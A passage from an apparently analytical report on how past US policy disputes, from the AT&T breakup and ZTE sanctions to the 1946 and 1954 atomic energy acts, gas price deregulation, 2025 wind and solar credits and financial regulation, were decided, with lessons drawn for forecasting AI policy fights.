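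The effect of the recusals is uncertain. Kauper thinks Smith would probably have dropped the case if he had been free to. The Federal Judicial Center, which relies mainly on Steve Coll's history *The Deal of the Century*, says Smith backed Baxter because other departments had intruded on Justice's territory. Kauper heard much of his account from Baxter, who had reason to remember acting without support. In both accounts, everyone with authority inside the Justice Department let the case continue, and its opponents in other departments needed Reagan to intervene.

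Baxter was also more flexible than his remark about eyeballs suggests. In July, The Christian Science Monitor's *White House backs action that could end AT&T suit* (1981) reported that the Justice Department had asked for an 11-month delay so that Congress could pass a law letting it drop the suit. Greene refused. AT&T then faced likely defeat in court and an unfriendly House of Representatives. In October the Senate passed a bill acceptable to the company, but Tim Wirth, who chaired the House subcommittee on telecommunications, opposed it and introduced a stricter one. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* attributes the company's decision to settle to the threat from Congress.

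Baxter and Brown signed a settlement on January 8, 1982, under which AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies but kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The settlement also freed AT&T from a 1956 court order that had barred it from selling computers. Greene reviewed the terms under the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to check that an antitrust settlement serves the public interest. He banned AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for seven years and let the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages. The final order dates from August 24, 1982, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Western Electric Company* (1982) records that a higher court affirmed it on February 28, 1983. The local companies separated from AT&T on January 1, 1984.

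One year after the signing, AT&T was under a binding order to break up but had not yet done so. That was far closer to the Antitrust Division's position than to Weinberger's or Baldrige's, so the division won. Most newspapers called the settlement a victory for AT&T because the company had kept its most profitable businesses. By then AT&T and its defenders in the cabinet had different interests, so a settlement that was good for AT&T was still a defeat for Weinberger.

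The Defense Department did get one clause, which required the local companies to maintain a central point of contact for national security and emergencies. Bolling complains that the settlement gave this office no defined budget or powers, and Greene accepted those concerns as legitimate.

The military had made the same argument before, with more success. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the department in 1953 urging it to drop the case, and Greene later found evidence that AT&T had written the letter. The case ended in 1956 without a breakup, after AT&T met privately with Attorney General Herbert Brownell at a resort. AT&T also contributed to the 1981 arguments by supplying data for a Defense Department study against the breakup, according to a court ruling reproduced by vLex. But the Justice Department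 had changed by then. Congressional hearings had embarrassed the Antitrust Division over the 1956 deal, Watergate had made political interference dangerous, and no attorney general was available to negotiate over Baxter's head.

Baxter, who settled the AT&T case for the government, was a free-market antitrust lawyer, not a populist. He objected specifically to an arrangement in which a company could use secure profits from regulated local service to undercut rivals in competitive markets. He hoped that separating the two kinds of business would let the government stop regulating the competitive part. On the day he settled with AT&T, he also dropped the government's 13-year-old case against IBM as without merit. A White House memo at the Reagan Library records a Republican congressman's complaint to Reagan about Baxter's view that manufacturers could legitimately set the prices shops charge.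 Gellhorn's *Antitrust and Trade Regulation*, a free-market review of the administration's first year, called Baxter's appointment excellent.

The AT&T breakup suggests that a prosecutor can beat most of the cabinet if he controls the lawsuit and can defend it in terms his own party accepts. Counting it as a populist win would exaggerate what populists can achieve in a Republican administration. A suit that attacked a frontier AI developer for its size alone would be more like the IBM case.

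### ZTE, 2018

ZTE made telephones and network equipment and depended on American parts. The company had settled with the United States over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. On April 16, 2018, the Commerce Department barred ZTE from buying American parts for seven years, saying it had broken the terms of the settlement. The ban nearly shut the company down.

Trump reversed course within a month. On May 13 he said on Twitter that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, and complained that too many jobs in China had been lost. In June the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

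National security hawks in both parties tried to block Trump's deal to lift sanctions on ZTE. Republicans Tom Cotton, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins joined four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, on an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text, published by Van Hollen's office in *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, forbade any federal official to modify the penalties and barred federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE or Huawei, a larger Chinese manufacturer. The senators managing the bill included the amendment in a package of agreed changes. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross lobbied against it on the night of the vote, as WHYY's *Senators move to reverse Trump's deal lifting sanctions on China's ZTE* reports, but failed to get it removed.

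On June 18 the Senate passed the bill by 85 votes to 10. The Verge's *Senate votes to reinstate ZTE ban that's nearly shut down the company* presented this as a vote to restore the ban, but senators were voting on the whole defense bill. Few of them would have rejected military pay and weapons to save Trump's deal, so the count is weak evidence of how many would have defied him over ZTE alone.

The House had already passed its own ban on federal purchases of ZTE and Huawei equipment. Its bill did not restore the penalties, according to Lightwave's *Anti-ZTE language dropped from defense bill*, so a conference committee of both chambers had to settle the difference. Meanwhile, ZTE put the $400 million in escrow under its deal with the Commerce Department, and the department lifted its ban on ZTE on July 13, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018). A week later,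 lawmakers disclosed that the negotiators had removed the penalties. Defense Daily reported that the final text kept the ban on federal purchases. Trump signed the bill on August 13.

Van Hollen blamed Republican leaders for giving in to Trump. He was not a neutral witness, but the order of events makes his explanation plausible. The hawks had controlled the Senate's text but lost control of the final one. By late July they were asking Congress to undo a settlement that ZTE had already paid for, rather than preserve a penalty still in force. The amendment had also never received its own recorded vote, so the negotiators could remove it without overriding one. Trump's ability to act before Congress probably mattered more than the number of senators who opposed him.

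In August 2019, a year after Trump signed the bill, ZTE could still buy American parts, so he and the Commerce Department had won on sales. The hawks had won on the narrower question of government purchases, and the first part of the purchasing ban took effect that month. Trump kept his discretion over what American companies may sell, and the division between sales and government purchases matters again in the dispute over AI chips.

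### Ligado, 2020

Ligado Networks, formerly LightSquared, had rights to satellite frequencies next to those used by GPS. It wanted to use them for a ground-based network serving 5G phones and connected devices. GPS receivers pick up faint signals from space, and the Pentagon feared that stronger signals on neighboring frequencies would drown them out. CSIS's *What the FCC Ligado Approval Means for U.S. Military Systems* dates the first application to 2011.

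The FCC licenses private use of the airwaves, and in 2020 the president could not tell its five commissioners how to vote. Ligado's airwaves plan needed three votes, and Military Times' *FCC has votes to approve spectrum plan Pentagon rejected* (2020) reported that all three Republican commissioners had voted in favor by Friday, April 17. That same day, the Defense and Transportation Departments announced that they and nearly a dozen federal agencies strongly opposed the plan. By Monday the two Democrats had also voted in favor, making the decision unanimous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ligado Wins Approval for Airwaves Plan U.S. Military Opposes* (2020).

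Hawkish language did not indicate which side officials took on Ligado, because both sides could describe their position as the one that strengthened the country against its rivals. FCC chairman Ajit Pai defended the approval as a step toward American leadership in 5G, and Attorney General William Barr and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo supported it too. The Pentagon said it would harm the military value of GPS. Pai added conditions meant to prevent interference, but they did not satisfy the military.

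The opponents then tried other offices. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai's Response Regarding Ligado's Application* describes a May 15 letter to Pai in which 32 senators complained that the order left GPS unprotected and that the FCC had rushed it. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that speaks for the executive branch on radio frequencies, asked the FCC to withdraw or change the approval and to suspend it in the meantime. In January 2021, the FCC refused to suspend it. A similar dispute might go differently now, because Trump signed an order in February 2025 that claims White House supervision over independent agencies.

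Congress gave the military more help in the defense act for 2021. According to Next TV's *NDAA Passage Puts Guard Rails on FCC's Ligado Approval*, the act required further study of the interference claims and barred Defense Department support for the network if the claims proved true. Trump vetoed the act, mainly over the legal protection of online platforms and the renaming of military bases, and the Senate completed the override 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021. That margin is a poor measure of senators' views on Ligado, just as the 85 to 10 vote was a poor measure of their views on ZTE.

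The Ligado provisions survived, unlike the ZTE penalties. In 2018 the House had passed nothing to restore the penalties, and Trump had personally committed to the reprieve. In 2020 members of the House Armed Services Committee also attacked the Ligado approval, and Trump had no deal of his own to defend. The provisions were also narrower, since they restricted the Pentagon's dealings with Ligado and left the FCC's order in place. Hawks using a defense bill have better prospects when they limit the military's own purchases or contracts than when they try to reverse the president directly.

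On April 20, 2021, a year after the vote, the approval was still in force but Ligado had no nationwide network. In September 2022 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review, ordered by Congress, which found that most ordinary GPS receivers would work normally but that the network would interfere with some high-precision receivers and with satellite terminals that the military uses. Ligado cancelled a planned trial in northern Virginia that month. It sued the government in October 2023 for as much as $39 billion and filed for bankruptcy in January 2025.

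Ligado blames the Defense and Commerce Departments for obstructing a lawful license, while its opponents point to the radio interference. Both explanations could be true, and nobody can say whether the company would have found enough money and customers without the dispute. But a wireless network needs lenders, equipment makers and large customers as well as a license, and an unresolved FCC petition and an openly hostile Pentagon gave all of them a reason to wait.

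Under the one-year test, the FCC majority and Ligado won, because the approval was the policy in force. The Pentagon got the practical result it wanted without overturning that policy. Forecasters therefore need to separate whether the FCC would approve the network, which depended on three votes, from whether the network would be running in three years, which also depended on people with no vote at the FCC. The same distinction applies to any AI decision that permits an activity without funding or requiring it.

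### The six questions applied

The table gives the answers a forecaster could have given shortly before each outcome. The entries on public attention are rough judgments because none is based on a poll.

| | AT&T, July 1981 | ZTE, early July 2018 | Ligado, early April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Will the administration drop the suit? | Will Congress restore the ban on sales? | Will the FCC allow a ground network? |
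| Who can act alone | Reagan, or Baxter | Nobody in Congress; Trump can end the ban himself | Any three of the five commissioners |
| Who can block | Nobody formally, though Baxter can make an order from Reagan embarrassing | Either chamber, the conference negotiators, or Trump with a veto | Nobody beforehand; Congress or a court later |
| Default outcome | The trial continues | Trump's deal takes effect | No ground network |
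| Public attention | High, with memories of Watergate | Moderate, mostly on China and trade | Low outside aviation, GPS and defense |
| Deadline or must-pass bill | Greene's ruling on AT&T's request | The defense bill | None before the vote; the defense bill afterwards |
| Policy one year on | A binding order to break up | Sales allowed, federal purchases restricted | Approval in force, no network |

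Counting prominent supporters would have led to the wrong prediction in all three main decisions. Most of Reagan's cabinet opposed the AT&T suit, the Senate had adopted the ZTE penalties, and a long list of federal agencies objected to Ligado. In each dispute, the winners needed fewer people to agree with them. Baxter needed only for Reagan to do nothing, Trump needed a handful of negotiators to delete a clause, and Ligado needed the votes of three commissioners.

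## Energy: atomic power, natural gas and renewable tax credits

Congress as a whole, rather than a few officials, decided the energy disputes of 1946, 1954, 1978 and 2025, and no faction had the votes to pass its own bill unchanged. The winners made concessions to gain support, and some of these turned out to matter far more, or far less, than expected once officials began to carry out the law.

### Civilian control of the atom, 1945 to 1946

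The Army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime program, and the War Department began drafting a peacetime atomic energy law in 1944. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on October 3, 1945. In a message to Congress the same day, Truman also asked for a commission with power to set security rules and penalties (Truman Library, 1945).

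The May-Johnson bill would formally have put a part-time commission in charge, but an administrator and a deputy would have held the daily power, and both could be serving military officers. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many researchers at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not. They had put up with military control during the war and wanted free scientific exchange back, and the bill would have punished security violations with ten years in prison. Their lobbying slowed the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held it up with a parliamentary maneuver.

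Truman stopped backing the bill as it lost support. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. This moved the Senate's legislation out of the Military Affairs Committee and let McMahon write his own bill. He introduced it on December 20, and it provided for five full-time civilian commissioners and civilian custody of the weapons.

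The politics shifted again in February 1946, when news broke that a Soviet defector had exposed a spy ring in Canada. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, already thought McMahon's bill was weak on security. He persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. The committee approved a version that would let the board appeal any of the civilian commission's decisions to the president. The vote was 10 to 1, with McMahon opposed, according to *Brass Hats Scheme to Keep Control of Atomic Energy* (Morrow, 1946), an article in a socialist newspaper hostile to the military. At a press conference on March 14, Truman agreed that officers should have a say but rejected the idea that "only the military can guard the national security" (Truman Library, 1946).

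The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on June 1. The House passed it by 265 to 79 on July 20, after adding a military member to the commission. Vandenberg had written the main concession to the military, but Time magazine reported that he led the senators in refusing the military member in conference and that the House backed down. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

A year later five civilians were running the whole program, so McMahon's side had won. The military had a liaison committee that could reach the president through the civilian secretaries of the armed forces. The scientists had won less than it seemed, because the act classified information about the design of atomic weapons from the moment anyone produced it and gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel and the plants that made or used it. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, find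 it ironic that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed this monopoly after spending their careers fighting big government.

The military regained custody of nuclear weapons, its main loss under the act, without any new law. The act allowed the president to direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. Truman left almost the entire stockpile with the civilians, but from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward the military obtained nearly all of it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The 1954 revision barely changed this clause.

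### Private reactors, 1954

Under the 1946 act, private companies could not own reactors, but they could run the government's. The new commission kept the Manhattan Project's contractor system because replacing it would have caused long delays. General Electric, Union Carbide and Du Pont learned the technology at public expense. Mazuzan and Walker consider keeping the contractors the only practical way to give industry access at that stage. The decision also gave companies the knowledge and motive to seek a new law.

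In 1950 the chemical company Monsanto offered to build, with its own money, reactors that would generate electricity and make plutonium for bombs. The next year the Atomic Energy Commission began letting approved companies study its secret reactor data. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, had left office and was campaigning to repeal the 1946 act he had administered. In 1953 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings with more than fifty witnesses from 46 companies, organizations and agencies. Several officials warned that the Soviet Union might win the race for peaceful atomic power. Fear of the Soviet Union, which had been used to justify strict government control in 1946, was now an argument for letting business in.

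Eisenhower asked Congress for a new atomic energy law in February 1954. Sterling Cole, the Republican chairman of the Joint Committee, refused to introduce the commission's drafts because they gave the president too much authority. His committee wrote its own bill and copied the licensing rules almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934. Opponents, who included supporters of publicly owned electricity, complained that the bill would create a private monopoly. These opponents were the nearest equivalent of today's antitrust populists.

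The House approved the bill 231 to 154 on July 26, and the Senate approved it 57 to 28 a day later. But on August 13 the Senate rejected the text negotiated by both chambers, 48 to 41, as Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242* records. Patents were one of the points in dispute. The commission and Eisenhower wanted companies to license inventions made under government contract to their competitors for a transition period, so that the early contractors could not shut out everyone else. The final law, which the Senate accepted on August 17 and Eisenhower signed on August 30, kept a five-year licensing rule.

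By August 1955 private companies could own reactors under license, a win for industry and its Republican allies. Their opponents had won the patent rule, and the government still owned the fuel. On safety, Congress told the commission to protect public health and let it set the standards, although the commission was also responsible for promoting the industry. Companies still hesitated to build without protection from the cost of an accident, and in 1957 Congress capped their liability.

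### Natural gas, 1977 to 1978

Federal price controls applied to natural gas that crossed state lines, but producers could charge what they liked for gas sold inside their own state. This encouraged producers to sell in-state, and buyers in the North ran short in the winter of 1976 to 1977. Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both chambers but disagreed about the remedy. Members from consuming states wanted controls everywhere, while members from Texas and other producing states wanted to abolish them.

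President Jimmy Carter sided mostly with the consumers. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Natural Gas Filibuster* describes his plan to extend price controls to gas sold in the state where it was produced, raise the ceiling to $1.75 per thousand cubic feet by 1978, and then let it rise with oil prices. The House passed the plan in August 1977. In the Senate, Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas Democrat, and James Pearson, a Kansas Republican, proposed lifting controls on new onshore gas at once and on new offshore gas by 1982. Carter's allies tried to kill the amendment and lost by 52 votes to 46. Opponents of deregulation then delayed the bill with a filibuster, but the Senate passed its own version on October 4.

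The two chambers had now passed nearly opposite bills, and their negotiators did not agree until August 17, 1978. In his *Natural Gas Legislation Remarks on the Congressional Conference Committee Report* (1978), Carter described the deal as the end of a 30-year debate. Two weeks later, in *Natural Gas Legislation Letters to the Members of the Senate*, he told senators that the bill involved far more than a balance between producers and consumers, because the country's international reputation was at stake. This appeal gave undecided senators a reason to vote for a compromise they disliked as gas policy.

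Howard Metzenbaum, an Ohio Democrat, moved to send the deal back with instructions to remove everything about gas prices. Such a motion could attract both senators who wanted stricter price controls and senators who wanted none. It failed 39 to 59 on September 19, according to Voteview, and the Senate accepted the deal 57 to 42 on September 27.

House leaders then joined the gas deal to four other energy measures, and a procedural vote to keep the package together passed by one vote. The House then adopted all five measures by 231 to 168 (Ballotpedia, *Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978*). Members who disliked the gas provisions could vote against them only by also rejecting $900 million in conservation grants for schools and hospitals, along with tax credits for homeowners. The League of Conservation Voters' *National Energy Act* (1978) counts a yes as the environmentalist vote because of the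 conservation measures. The final margin is therefore as poor a guide to opinion on gas as the defense bill votes were to opinion on ZTE and Ligado. The one-vote margin is better evidence, since members knew what splitting the package would mean.

Carter signed the law in November 1978. It set separate price ceilings for many kinds of gas, put gas sold within a state under federal limits for the first time, and made industrial users pay some of the higher costs. In return, most controls would end by 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Approves Measure to Remove Federal Natural Gas Price Regulations*.

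In November 1979, a year after the signing, controls covered more gas than before, so Carter and the consuming states won by the one-year test. But the producers had won the more valuable half of the bargain, because their opponents now needed a new law to keep controls, whereas before 1978 the producers had needed one to end them. Congress left only a limited standby power to bring controls back. Controls on most new gas ended in January 1985, a little over seven years after the Senate had first voted for deregulation. A forecaster should record the changes a law schedules for later as well as those it makes in its first year.

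### Wind and solar tax credits, 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats passed in 2022, gave wind and solar developers tax credits that would last into the 2030s. In 2025, Republicans set out to cut the credits to help pay for a large tax bill. House hardliners wanted to end them almost immediately. Several Republican senators, including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, Joni Ernst of Iowa, John Curtis of Utah and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, wanted a slower end to protect projects in their states. Iowa, for example, gets more than half its electricity from wind.

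The decisive term was "begin construction". Wind and solar farms take years to finish, so it matters greatly whether a project must start or finish by the deadline. The texts changed as follows:

| Text | Terms for new wind and solar projects |
|---|---|
| House, May | Start within 60 days of enactment and operate by the end of 2028 |
| Senate Finance Committee, June 16 | Credits shrink for projects that start in 2026 or later |
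| Senate leaders, June 27 | Operate by the deadline, plus a new tax on projects that break limits on foreign materials |
| Amendment by Ernst, Murkowski and others | Full credits for projects that start by the end of 2027 |
| Law, July 4 | Start by July 4, 2026, or operate by the end of 2027 |

*"One Big Beautiful Bill Act" becomes law*, by Crux, a company that trades in these credits, names Murkowski, Curtis and Tillis as leaders of the resistance to the June 27 text. Axios (2025) describes a night of negotiation before the compromise appeared on July 1. The law firm Pillsbury lists the removal of the new tax among the main changes. Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that avoids the filibuster, so they needed only 50 senators and the vice president.

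The Senate adopted the new text by 51 to 50 with Murkowski against it, then passed the whole bill by the same margin with her support. Senators had already removed the suspension of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, names Tillis, Susan Collins and Rand Paul as the Republicans who opposed the final bill. One more defection would have defeated it, so any senator who supported it could have demanded a concession on wind and solar. Few were willing to defeat the tax cuts over wind and solar. Without a bill, wind and solar developers would have kept their credits, but most people would have faced higher income taxes in 2026.

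The House accepted the Senate's text by 218 to 214 on July 3, although it was more generous to wind and solar than the hardliners' own text. Some hardliners said that Trump had promised strict enforcement. Three days after signing the law, he ordered the Treasury to write new guidance within 45 days. *Effects Of "One Big Beautiful Bill" On Projects* (Martin, Burton and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order required the department to restrict the easy ways of proving that construction had begun "unless a substantial portion of a subject facility has been built".

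The best-known of those ways was to spend 5% of a project's cost. The developer of a $100 million solar farm could buy $5 million of equipment, store it and qualify. On August 15, 2025, the Treasury abolished this option for all but the smallest solar projects. Developers of other projects now had to start significant physical work, such as digging foundations. However, the department did not require them to build a substantial portion of the project, and they still had four years to finish. Senators had some influence on the guidance too. Curtis and Chuck Grassley of Iowa had delayed the confirmation of Treasury nominees until they could see whether it followed the law.

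The deadline passed on July 4, 2026, a year after the signing. New projects now get the credit only if they operate by the end of 2027, which few large ones can do if they start now. After a year, the policy was therefore closer to the hardliners' position, though projects that had started in time kept their credits and may open as late as 2030. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, states that thousands of projects lost access by missing the deadline. It wrongly says that a project must meet both dates, so its figure may include some that can still qualify.

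### The four decisions compared

Each column gives the position at the date shown, except for the last row. The entries on public attention are again rough judgments.

| | Atomic control, Feb. 1946 | Private reactors, May 1954 | Gas prices, Aug. 1978 | Tax credits, late June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Will civilians take over the program? | May companies own reactors? | When will price controls end? | When will the credits end? |
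| Who can act alone | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but the Treasury can define "begin construction" |
| Who can block | Either chamber, or Truman | Either chamber, or Eisenhower | Either chamber, a filibuster, or Carter | Four Republican senators, a few House Republicans, or Trump |
| Default outcome | The Army keeps control | Government monopoly | Controls only on gas that crosses state lines | Credits last into the 2030s |
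| Public attention | High | Moderate | High on energy, low on the formulas | Low, because taxes and Medicaid dominated |
| Deadline or must-pass bill | None, but the Army's program was losing staff | None | October adjournment | Tax bill, with a July 4 target |
| Policy one year on | Civilian commission with military liaison | Licensed private reactors, government-owned fuel | Wider controls, most due to end by 1985 | Credits closed to most new projects |

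### How a partial win grows

A faction that accepts half of what it wants in a statute can gain more if its allies carry out the law, because they can interpret vague terms in its favor. The legislators who negotiated the compromise have no vote on that interpretation. Murkowski, for example, had a decisive vote on July 1 but no comparable power a week later. The hardliners could therefore accept the Senate's text on wind and solar.

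Gains of this kind depend on who holds the office. The same statute applied under Truman and Eisenhower, but the military received the weapons mainly under Eisenhower. A fixed date is less fragile, because the gas producers needed no sympathetic official after 1978 as long as Congress did not pass another law before 1985. Opponents can also resist during implementation, as Grassley and Curtis did with the nominees, and companies can sue when an agency goes beyond the statute.

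Forecasters should therefore check which terms in a bill an official will define and when its rules lapse. In an AI testing law, the equivalent of "begin construction" would be the definition of a frontier model, which determines the companies that must submit to tests. Trump's appointees would write that definition until January 2029, so Democrats who accept vague wording to win his signature should expect a narrow reading. A numerical threshold in the statute would protect them better, but developers could design models to stay below it, and Congress would have to pass another law to change it.

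## Finance: deposit insurance, derivatives, bank size and stablecoins

A disaster ought to help populists, because it draws public attention, which weakens industry lobbyists. Congress rewrote the banking laws after the crashes of 1929 and 2008, but only the earlier law split up the largest banks. The industry won two big decisions that Congress made in calmer times, on derivatives in 2000 and on stablecoins in 2025. One proposal for testing AI would copy the industry-run body that supervises stockbrokers.

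### Deposit insurance, 1933

Before 1934, Americans whose bank failed could lose their savings. More than 600 banks a year failed between 1921 and 1929, ten times the rate of the decade before, according to the FDIC, the agency that now insures deposits. *The Great Deposit Insurance Debate* (Flood, 1992) notes that proposals for government deposit insurance had by then failed in Congress more than 150 times in 50 years.

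Henry Steagall, an Alabama Democrat who chaired the House Banking and Currency Committee, championed deposit insurance in 1933. His opponents included President Franklin Roosevelt, Treasury Secretary William Woodin, the American Bankers Association and Carter Glass, the Virginia Democrat who led the Senate on banking. American Heritage attributes Roosevelt's doubts to moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Insured depositors would have no reason to avoid a reckless bank. The big-city banks also objected to the cost, because they held most of the deposits and would pay most of the premiums, while they expected small state-chartered banks to cause most of the losses. Steagall's supporters, who wanted to protect small banks, were the closest to antitrust populists in this dispute.

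On February 14, 1933, Michigan closed its banks to stop a run. Most other states had done the same by March 4, when Roosevelt took office. Two days later he closed every bank in the country for nine days. Glass was working on a reform bill that would separate ordinary banking from dealing in securities. Steagall introduced his own bill on May 17. On May 19 Arthur Vandenberg, the Michigan Republican who later brokered the military's role in atomic energy, proposed adding deposit insurance to Glass's bill. Each chamber passed its version within about a week. On June 13 they approved a combined text, the House by 191 to 6 and the Senate without a recorded vote, and Roosevelt signed it on June 16.

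Steagall and Glass needed each other. Federal Reserve History's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* records that Steagall agreed to support Glass's act once it allowed deposit insurance. Roosevelt could have stopped the insurance only by vetoing the rest of the reform too, and letters in favor of insurance were pouring in. Flood adds that the crisis had made far more radical proposals respectable, including dictatorship and state socialism, so insurance now looked moderate. Huey Long of Louisiana, the best-known populist in the Senate, had filibustered Glass's bill in January but spoke for the final one.

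The opponents did get safeguards. Flood rejects the common view that Congress ignored moral hazard, noting that the act also raised capital requirements for new national banks, limited interest on deposits and let regulators remove a bank's managers. The first insurance scheme was temporary and covered deposits only up to $2,500, according to *FDIC Created*. Congress extended it on June 16, 1934, a year after Roosevelt signed the act, which was a victory for Steagall. In its history of its first fifty years, the FDIC suggests that insurance also helped small banks by reducing the pressure to merge, and that it may have helped preserve state laws that restricted branches, which kept large banks out of small towns.

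### Over-the-counter derivatives, 1998 to 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a swap, one common type, a company with a variable-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable rate in return. Futures exchanges standardize their contracts and collect deposits against losses. Banks instead arranged swaps privately, or "over the counter", and no regulator could see who owed what to whom. *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the dispute, puts this market at $29 trillion in notional value in 1998. Notional value is the sum the parties use to calculate their payments, and far less money was at risk.

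In early 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), planned to ask the public whether the commission's rules for private derivatives needed to change. Lawrence Summers, the deputy treasury secretary, reportedly telephoned to say that 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the industry, repeats this account. Officials met in April but did not settle the matter, and POGO, a watchdog group, has described the documents from that meeting.

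Born published her questions on May 7. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt replied within hours. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had authority over these contracts. Their legal argument had some merit, because federal law generally required futures to trade on an exchange. If swaps counted as futures, a party losing money might persuade a court to cancel the contract.

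The CFTC was an independent agency, so the Treasury could not order Born to stop and asked Congress to stop her instead. The Treasury told a House committee that it had negotiated compromise wording with companies that wanted a broader law. Summers told senators that Born's questions worried everyone with an interest in the market (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony*). Born warned the House on July 24 that the bill would prevent her agency from acting even in an emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998), and she repeated the objection to the Senate six days later.

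In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve brought together a group of banks and securities firms, which put in $3.6 billion to rescue it. Congress nevertheless used a large spending bill in October to bar the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, also asked Rubin for a study. According to the record of a later U.S. Senate hearing, they did so because of the turmoil in the markets and the prospect that the CFTC would regulate on its own.

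Born left office in 1999. That November, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which included her successor, unanimously recommended exempting most private derivatives between large, experienced parties. Congress put the exemption into another spending bill, and President Bill Clinton signed it on December 21, 2000. The law also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to these contracts.

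A year later the exemption was fully in force, so the Treasury and the banks had won. Born had less power than William Baxter had over the AT&T lawsuit, because she had taken only the first step toward a rule. Her opponents needed a clause in a spending bill, which leaders of both parties were willing to provide, whereas Baxter's had needed Reagan to intervene personally, which he was reluctant to do. Few voters had heard of swaps, and nobody who could have blocked the clause was on her side.

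In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created to explain the 2008 crash, called the 2000 law a key turning point in the lead-up. The commission's majority found that private derivatives had contributed significantly to the crash in three ways. Credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, had encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities. Other derivatives had let investors place more bets on the same mortgages. When the housing market fell, the insurer AIG could not cover the swaps it had sold, and the government committed more than $180 billion to keep it from failing.

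The commission split 6 to 4, and all four Republican appointees dissented. Three of them listed ten causes of the crisis, including a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed federal housing policy. The majority's case is strong on AIG, which a regulator could have forced to hold collateral. It does not prove that Born would have prevented the crisis, because credit default swaps were still a small market in 1998 and she had only asked questions about regulation.

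### Bank size, trading and swaps, 2010

Americans for Financial Reform's *Summary of the SAFE Banking Act (a.k.a. Brown-Kaufman amendment)* (2010) cites an estimate that the assets of the six largest banks had risen from 17% to 63% of national output in 15 years. After the crash, two Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware, proposed to reverse this growth in an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. According to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*, the amendment would have barred any bank from holding more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. It would also have capped a bank's other debts at 2% of national output, or 3% for a financial company that owned no bank.

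The amendment lost on May 6, 2010, by 61 votes to 33. Three Republicans, Richard Shelby, Tom Coburn and John Ensign, joined 30 Democrats in support (Huffington Post, 2010). The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, voted for it, but Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Banking Committee and had written the main bill, voted against it, as did 26 other members of the Democratic caucus. The Nation's *Financial Oligarchy Prevails As 27 Senate Dems Join GOP* attributes the result to the power of the big banks. The Obama administration also opposed the caps, preferring to make large banks hold more capital and to give regulators a way to wind up a failing one.

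The Volcker rule got further because President Barack Obama supported it. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, wanted to stop banks with insured deposits from trading for their own profit. Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin wrote a stricter version than Dodd's, but the Senate never voted on it. On May 21 an article at Common Dreams (2010) predicted that officials would get wide discretion and "completely fudge the issue". This was too pessimistic about the ban, because negotiators for the two chambers then adopted much of the stricter text. They did let banks put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds. The prediction was roughly right about the delay, since five agencies needed until December 2013 to write the rule and banks did not have to comply until July 2015.

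Blanche Lincoln, an Arkansas Democrat facing a primary challenger from the left, wanted to make banks move their swaps dealing into separate companies that could not draw on emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. As chair of the Agriculture Committee, she had a role in writing the bill, and the Congressional Record (2010) for May 12 lists the text before the Senate as a joint substitute by Dodd and Lincoln. Her limit was already in the bill, so opponents needed votes to remove it, while Brown and Kaufman needed votes to add theirs.

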